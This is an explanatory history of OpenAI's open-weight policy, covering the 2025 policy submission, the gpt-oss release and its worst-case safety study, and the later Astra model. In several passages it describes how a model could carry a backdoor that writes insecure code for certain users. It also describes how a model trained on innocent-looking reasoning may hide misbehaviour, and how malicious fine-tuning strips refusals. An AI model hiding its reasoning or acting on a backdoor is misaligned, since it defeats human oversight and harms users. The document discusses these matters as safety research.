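Still, it was possible to raise the subject with this audience, and Anthropic did so in the same consultation, as a national security issue. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to threaten national security, but it used the result to argue that the government must be able to test future models quickly when someone releases them "onto the open internet". OpenAI had made roughly the same argument a year earlier and could have made it again.

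The submission replaced these conditions with an argument about rivalry with China. OpenAI's earlier comment to the NTIA had not named China and had referred only to "countries of concern to the United States". In the submission, Lehane contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", using the abbreviation for the Chinese Communist Party. Altman had already written about AI in these terms in July 2024, but the rivalry was new to OpenAI's policy on open weights.

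The change of reasons could affect which models companies release. If an American company had a model that could guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, OpenAI's 2024 advice would give it a reason to keep the weights private for the time being. Lehane's proposed balance between protecting intellectual property and winning users from China doesn't take the pathogen into account. If a Chinese developer were about to publish a similar model, that balance might favour publishing first. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would still have stopped OpenAI from releasing such a model, but it did not bind anyone else.

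### Keeping open weights from China

Lehane wanted to prohibit China and a small group of countries aligned with it from "accessing democratic AI systems". A company can roughly enforce such a rule on its API by refusing customers from certain countries, and customs officers can seize some smuggled chips. But once a developer puts weights on a public website, people in China can download them, and if the website blocks Chinese visitors, someone in another country can send them a copy. OpenAI therefore could not make open models available to friendly countries and also keep them from China, and Lehane did not say how he would resolve this conflict.

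The plan makes more sense if the open models are weaker than the closed ones. The United States could then keep its best models behind APIs, restrict chip sales, and accept that China would get the open ones. A LinkedIn post by Lehane on 31 March gives some support to this reading. He wrote that open models would put tools "into the hands of developers around the world" and that closed ones would "protect America's strategic advantage and prevent misuse". After R1, letting China have the open models may also have done little harm, because Chinese developers would not gain much from an American model no better than their own.

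This only works if someone decides how far an open model must trail the best closed one, and OpenAI proposed no rule for that. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the software company Databricks, told Goldman that OpenAI was "talking out of both sides" by presenting open models as dangerous while trying to benefit from the community around them.

### The proposed ban on Chinese models

The submission also included a proposal on other developers' open models. Lehane listed possible security requirements for data centres in first-tier countries, including a ban on Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's chips, and on Chinese-made "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It is unclear whether he thought this described all Chinese models or only some.

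The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, took OpenAI's submission as a call to ban Chinese models in every first-tier country. It accused OpenAI of preaching free markets while asking the state to shut out a competitor. OpenAI then told the technology news site TechCrunch that it was not asking for restrictions on people who used models like DeepSeek's. It said it wanted to let more countries buy American computing power, provided their data centres did not rely on Chinese technology that posed security risks.

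This explanation fits the ban's place in the document's list of conditions for data centres. But such a condition could still affect a lot of people, because most companies that want to run a large open-weight model rent computers in a data centre. If data centres in France and Japan had to refuse R1 to get American chips, a company there could legally use the model but would have great difficulty finding anywhere to run it.

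The Internet Governance Project had a better objection, that OpenAI had confused DeepSeek's model with its service. Lehane warned that users of DeepSeek risked their privacy, because Chinese law requires the company to hand over user data on demand. That is a reasonable worry about the app and the API, which send each question to DeepSeek. But a hospital that runs R1 on its own computers sends DeepSeek no data to hand over.

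Lehane's other concerns apply at least partly to downloaded weights. He feared that the Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. A developer could in principle train a model to behave badly in rare situations, such as by writing insecure code for certain users, and the hospital would download this flaw along with the model. But DeepSeek could not change the hospital's copy afterwards, and experts could examine it for as long as they liked. Lehane himself proposed that the government test foreign models for such back doors, which would be a more precise remedy than a ban based on a model's origin.

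He also complained that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud. This is a weak reason to treat Chinese open models differently from American ones, since anyone who has the weights of a model from either country can cheaply remove its refusals.

In May 2025 Trump confirmed that he would rescind the diffusion rule, the framework on which OpenAI had based these proposals. Officials were still negotiating possible limits on the use of Chinese models in August 2026, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). These talks were separate from a new framework for testing models before release, which explicitly does not restrict open models once they are out.

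### The announcement and two delays

On 31 March 2025, eighteen days after the submission, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight reasoning model within months. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion.

Altman said OpenAI would test the model under its Preparedness Framework like any other, and do extra work because people would modify it after release. OpenAI was thus applying to its own model a precaution it had dropped from its advice to the government.

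Several people in the industry told Goldman that DeepSeek was only part of the explanation. Some customers cannot use a model on OpenAI's servers. A bank may have to keep customer data on its own computers, and a factory may want AI in machines with no internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, said an open model would let OpenAI serve such customers without turning to another company's model. Rao thought OpenAI also wanted to regain the influence among developers that it had lost to Meta. Altman mocked Meta's licence, which excluded services with more than 700 million monthly users, and promised not to do "anything silly" of that kind.

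OpenAI also had to avoid competing with its own paid products, so Rao predicted a model that was big but not too big. Altman's 2022 plan was based on similar reasoning.

The release then slipped twice. On 10 June Altman wrote on X that the model would arrive later in the summer instead of June, because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. He did not say what it was. By early July OpenAI was planning to release the model the following week, but on 11 July Altman postponed it again without giving a new date. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because weights cannot be taken back once they are public, a problem Lehane had not mentioned to the White House in March.

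## The gpt-oss release of August 2025 and what followed

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, as *The Re-Opening of OpenAI* reported. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) incorrectly dated GPT-2 to 2020.

The larger model has 117 billion parameters and the smaller one 21 billion. Both use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks four of them for each token. The larger model uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, which makes it quick and cheap to run. OpenAI also compressed most of the weights to just over four bits each, so the larger model fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which many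 laptops have.

OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), that the larger model nearly equalled o4-mini on reasoning tests and that the smaller one did about as well as o3-mini. o4-mini and o3-mini were small, inexpensive models in OpenAI's paid range, well below o3. The open models also knew less. When OpenAI tested models without web access on public facts about people, gpt-oss-120b gave false answers 49% of the time and o4-mini 36%, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document published with the weights.

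OpenAI kept Altman's promise not to copy Meta's restrictions by choosing the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the models. Within days the company launched GPT-5, its new flagship model, but kept those weights private. The technology analyst Benedict Evans was sceptical of OpenAI's motive for releasing the open models. He wrote in his newsletter issue *10 August* that Meta and then several Chinese companies had released very good open models, and that Altman had concluded that "relevance might be more important than principles".

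### What OpenAI kept back

The gpt-oss models are not open-source AI by the stricter definition, although "oss" usually stands for open-source software. OpenAI published neither the training data nor the full training code. It described the data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, and said it had used techniques similar to those behind o3 to teach the models to reason. DeepSeek had explained its method in far more detail in January.

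Goldman reported that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought OpenAI had deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known components so that it could release a useful model without revealing any of the techniques in its best models. The model card briefly describes the router, which scores every expert, selects the top four and weights their outputs by those scores, although Goldman wrote that OpenAI had not described it. This doesn't affect Patel's point, because routers of that kind were already common knowledge.

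Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that Meta and the French company Mistral also left proprietary information out of their open releases. He considered this the best a company could do if it wanted to help developers without endangering its main business. That is a fair defence of gpt-oss as a product, but the omissions meant that outsiders still could not learn how OpenAI built its flagship models, part of what the Reddit user had asked about in January when he mentioned publishing research.

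Some also complained that OpenAI had compared gpt-oss only with its own models and not with Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its results and would let other people run further tests and "make up their own minds". This is a better answer for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anyone can run the comparison without OpenAI's permission.

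The gpt-oss models were more open than OpenAI's paid reasoning models in that users can read their full chain of reasoning, whereas o1's users saw only a summary. OpenAI had also avoided rewarding or punishing the models for what they wrote in that chain, because a model trained to produce innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its misbehaviour. Researchers could therefore use gpt-oss to study whether reading a model's reasoning reliably reveals misbehaviour.

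### The new Preparedness Framework

OpenAI assessed the release under the second version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, two weeks after Altman announced the open model. In this version, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium ratings and kept only High, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that create an unprecedented one.

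The 2023 rule allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or lower. Under the new version, OpenAI can deploy a model rated High if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leadership still decides whether they do, on the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group. A model rated below High needs no safeguards under this policy, so OpenAI can publish its weights.

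OpenAI also narrowed the framework to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It removed persuasion, which it planned to handle through usage rules and investigations of misuse, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Neither measure works against someone who runs a propaganda campaign with downloaded weights.

The new version dealt with open weights more directly than the old one. Tests of a model should include fine-tuning if OpenAI planned to publish its weights, and publishing the weights of a model already available through the API could require a fresh assessment. But of the three kinds of protection against malicious users that OpenAI listed, monitoring and restricted access work only through an API, so an open-weight model could rely only on the third, trained refusals. Unless OpenAI found another kind of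 safeguard, the model's capabilities had to be below High.

One clause could loosen this limit. If another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements, provided it said so publicly, judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stayed more protective than the other developer. The last condition would be hard to meet with open weights. If a Chinese company released the weights of a High model and OpenAI did the same, users could remove the refusals from either model just as easily, so OpenAI could hardly claim to be more protective.

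*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected to the loss of the two lower ratings. Everyone had agreed that Medium models were acceptable, but the ratings had helped people compare models. For example, OpenAI's official finding on gpt-oss was that the model was not High, so a reader has to study the test results to judge how close it came.

### The worst-case study

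Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. OpenAI's paper on the safety of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), pointed out that this measures the model as released, while an attacker can change it. The paper instead examined how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss, and whether it would let people do more harm than they already could with other models.

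OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training tools to make one version of gpt-oss-120b as capable as they could in biology and another in cybersecurity. They called this malicious fine-tuning. They left out AI research because gpt-oss was far below OpenAI's High capability threshold in that area and further training seemed unlikely to change that.

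Additional training easily removed gpt-oss's refusals. The model then complied with nearly every unsafe request and kept its general abilities, which confirmed what researchers had found with other open models. The case for releasing it therefore had to rest on what it was unable to do rather than on its safe behaviour.

The most important comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below High in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on every internal test except one, where it scored one point higher. It answered written questions well but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference, and no model could break into a simulated computer network unaided. The failures were mostly general, such as stopping too early or managing time badly. The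 Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after malicious fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored about as well as the release version of gpt-oss. The researchers had not fine-tuned the Chinese models for harm, so the comparison probably understated what an attacker could do with them. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological danger from open models but would not significantly increase it.

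This second finding depended partly on timing. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, found in its own tests that the modified gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528, then the strongest open model available for comparison. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio to include, but OpenAI compared them itself and reported that they had caught up with the modified gpt-oss. OpenAI would have had a weaker case that gpt-oss added little to what was already available if it had released the model before those two.

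Wallace and colleagues saw the danger in relying on such comparisons. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, open models can reach High or Critical without any single release making much difference. They wanted developers to consider the absolute level of risk too. OpenAI's High threshold in biology reflects absolute risk because its baseline is fixed: it is defined by the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of models.

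The paper also reports a discouraging result about training data. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material. This could have been a lasting safeguard, because it is harder for an attacker to restore missing knowledge than to remove a refusal. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction. Halving the material is a mild measure, and a more thorough removal might still work. Still, the result shows that developers can't assume a model lacks dangerous knowledge just because they trained it on less biology.

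### How far the safety case can be trusted

The release closely followed the reasoning in OpenAI's 2024 comment. In the model card, OpenAI repeated its advice that developers should test for malicious modification, describing this as one of its "longstanding views". It also went further than its cost threshold required, if only the main training run counts. For gpt-oss-120b, that run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek had assumed for its own, slightly weaker chips. OpenAI had thought nobody needed to assess models that cheap. Altman also counted the research behind gpt-oss and called it the result of billions of dollars.

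The obvious weakness is that OpenAI assessed itself. It designed most of the tests, decided what counted as High and had a commercial interest in publishing. It did ask three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. They received an early draft and unpublished details, and could question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent, and published its reasons for declining the other three urgent ones.

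At the reviewers' suggestion, OpenAI improved the study by adding training data on laboratory mistakes, which made the simulated attacker stronger, and a new test that the model could not have seen online. The reviewers assessed the method, but OpenAI made the decision to publish. Outsiders can use the released weights to repeat the study, but not exactly, because OpenAI described its malicious training only in general terms and kept the modified models private. It had good reason to withhold the details, since a full description would have helped a real attacker.

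The other weakness, which MIRI had raised in 2024, is that a test cannot prove that a capability is absent. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that better tools, more data or further training on the material OpenAI had removed might bring out more capability. In its own framework, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The company also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in gpt-oss after its release. Their findings could help the developers of later models, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw the weights it had released.

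These doubts don't show that publishing gpt-oss was a mistake. The model still made elementary errors in cyberattacks and had comparable open rivals in biology, which left a fair margin for abilities that testing had missed. The same method would be much less reassuring for a model just below the High threshold. Outside OpenAI, the debate went beyond this technical question. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, some people welcomed the release as a victory for transparency, while others feared that it would speed up malicious uses of advanced AI.

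### The political case for gpt-oss

On the day of the release, OpenAI also published a policy post, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). In it, OpenAI quoted the sentence from its March submission that called open versus closed a "false choice", and developed the argument about China. OpenAI argued that countries adopting American models also choose an ecosystem of American technology and democratic norms, which makes the models a form of "soft power". It hoped that gpt-oss would persuade "swing states", countries that could build on either American or Chinese technology, to choose American technology.

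The post also gave a more practical reason, which was that governments and institutions barred from sending data abroad can run gpt-oss on their own machines. The same day, OpenAI Global Affairs (2025) added an economic argument in its newsletter piece *Open Weights and Open Gates*, citing a Harvard study that valued the world's open-source software at nearly $9 trillion to its users.

OpenAI's policy post did not mention the worst-case study or suggest that other developers run similar tests, so engineers got a detailed safety case while policymakers got an argument about American influence, as they had in March. The post also called OpenAI's support for open models "a consistent theme" and cited GPT-2, CLIP and Whisper as earlier examples, but omitted GPT-3 and GPT-4. Altman had described that record more candidly six months earlier, when he said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history.

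OpenAI put gpt-oss on Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, under a licence that does not exclude China. In March, Lehane had asked for China to be excluded, but OpenAI evidently preferred wide adoption for a model of this strength.

### Open weights after gpt-oss

OpenAI's ability to publish weights depended on its agreement with Microsoft as well as its own safety approval. On 28 October 2025, in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced a revised agreement under which it was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". It did not explain the criteria. They could be a maximum capability, set to protect the value of the models to which Microsoft had exclusive rights, or a minimum standard of quality.

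The word "now" suggests that the earlier contract had restricted such releases, although it had not prevented gpt-oss, which Microsoft had supported at launch with versions for Windows. Whatever the exact terms, OpenAI's decisions about open weights depended partly on its contract with its largest partner. Microsoft says it later agreed to make its licence non-exclusive, which removed one possible reason for it to object.

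The day after the October announcement, OpenAI released two more open-weight models, described in its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). They are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify text according to rules the developer supplies. For example, a company running a chatbot on its own computers could use one to catch requests for help with fraud. The models let other developers build some of the system-level safeguards that OpenAI's API customers already had.

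The safeguard models were adaptations of gpt-oss, not a stronger successor. In spring 2026, a user on OpenAI's forum posted *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, asking for a new 48-billion-parameter model trained on the answers of the closed model GPT-5.5. OpenAI listed nine releases on its research pages between July and early November 2026, from GPT-5.6 to an image generator, none of them open-weight.

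OpenAI nevertheless continued to defend open weights in Washington. In July 2026, while officials and politicians debated how to respond to Chinese models such as Kimi K3, it signed an industry letter opposing premature restrictions on open-weight models. By then, other companies were releasing such models much more than OpenAI was. The letter was a firmer position on legal restrictions than Lehane's "if any" of March 2025, though "premature" leaves room for restrictions later.

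### Astra and the limit on open release

OpenAI's flagship models had meanwhile become too capable for open release under its own rule. In July 2025, the month before gpt-oss came out, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology. Its models were still well below High in cybersecurity that summer, but later ones reached that level (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*).

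On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a coming model called Astra. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, its first at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". Thirteen months earlier, gpt-oss had failed to break into a simulated network even after special training.

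Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. It limited access to the most powerful cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If its systems detect suspicious activity, OpenAI may ask ChatGPT users to review the action, and it stops API customers' tasks. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

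These protections all depend on OpenAI running the model, so OpenAI's rule let it sell access to Astra but gave it no apparent way to publish the weights. The same would apply to a considerably weaker model that OpenAI rated only High.

Wallace and colleagues had warned in 2025 that small open models might also reach High if progress continued. They thought developers would then need models that resist harmful fine-tuning, and that society would need better defences against biological and cyber threats, as OpenAI had argued in 2024. Strong capabilities were becoming cheaper. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, advertising nearly the same intelligence as Astra in coding and computer use at a fifth of the price.
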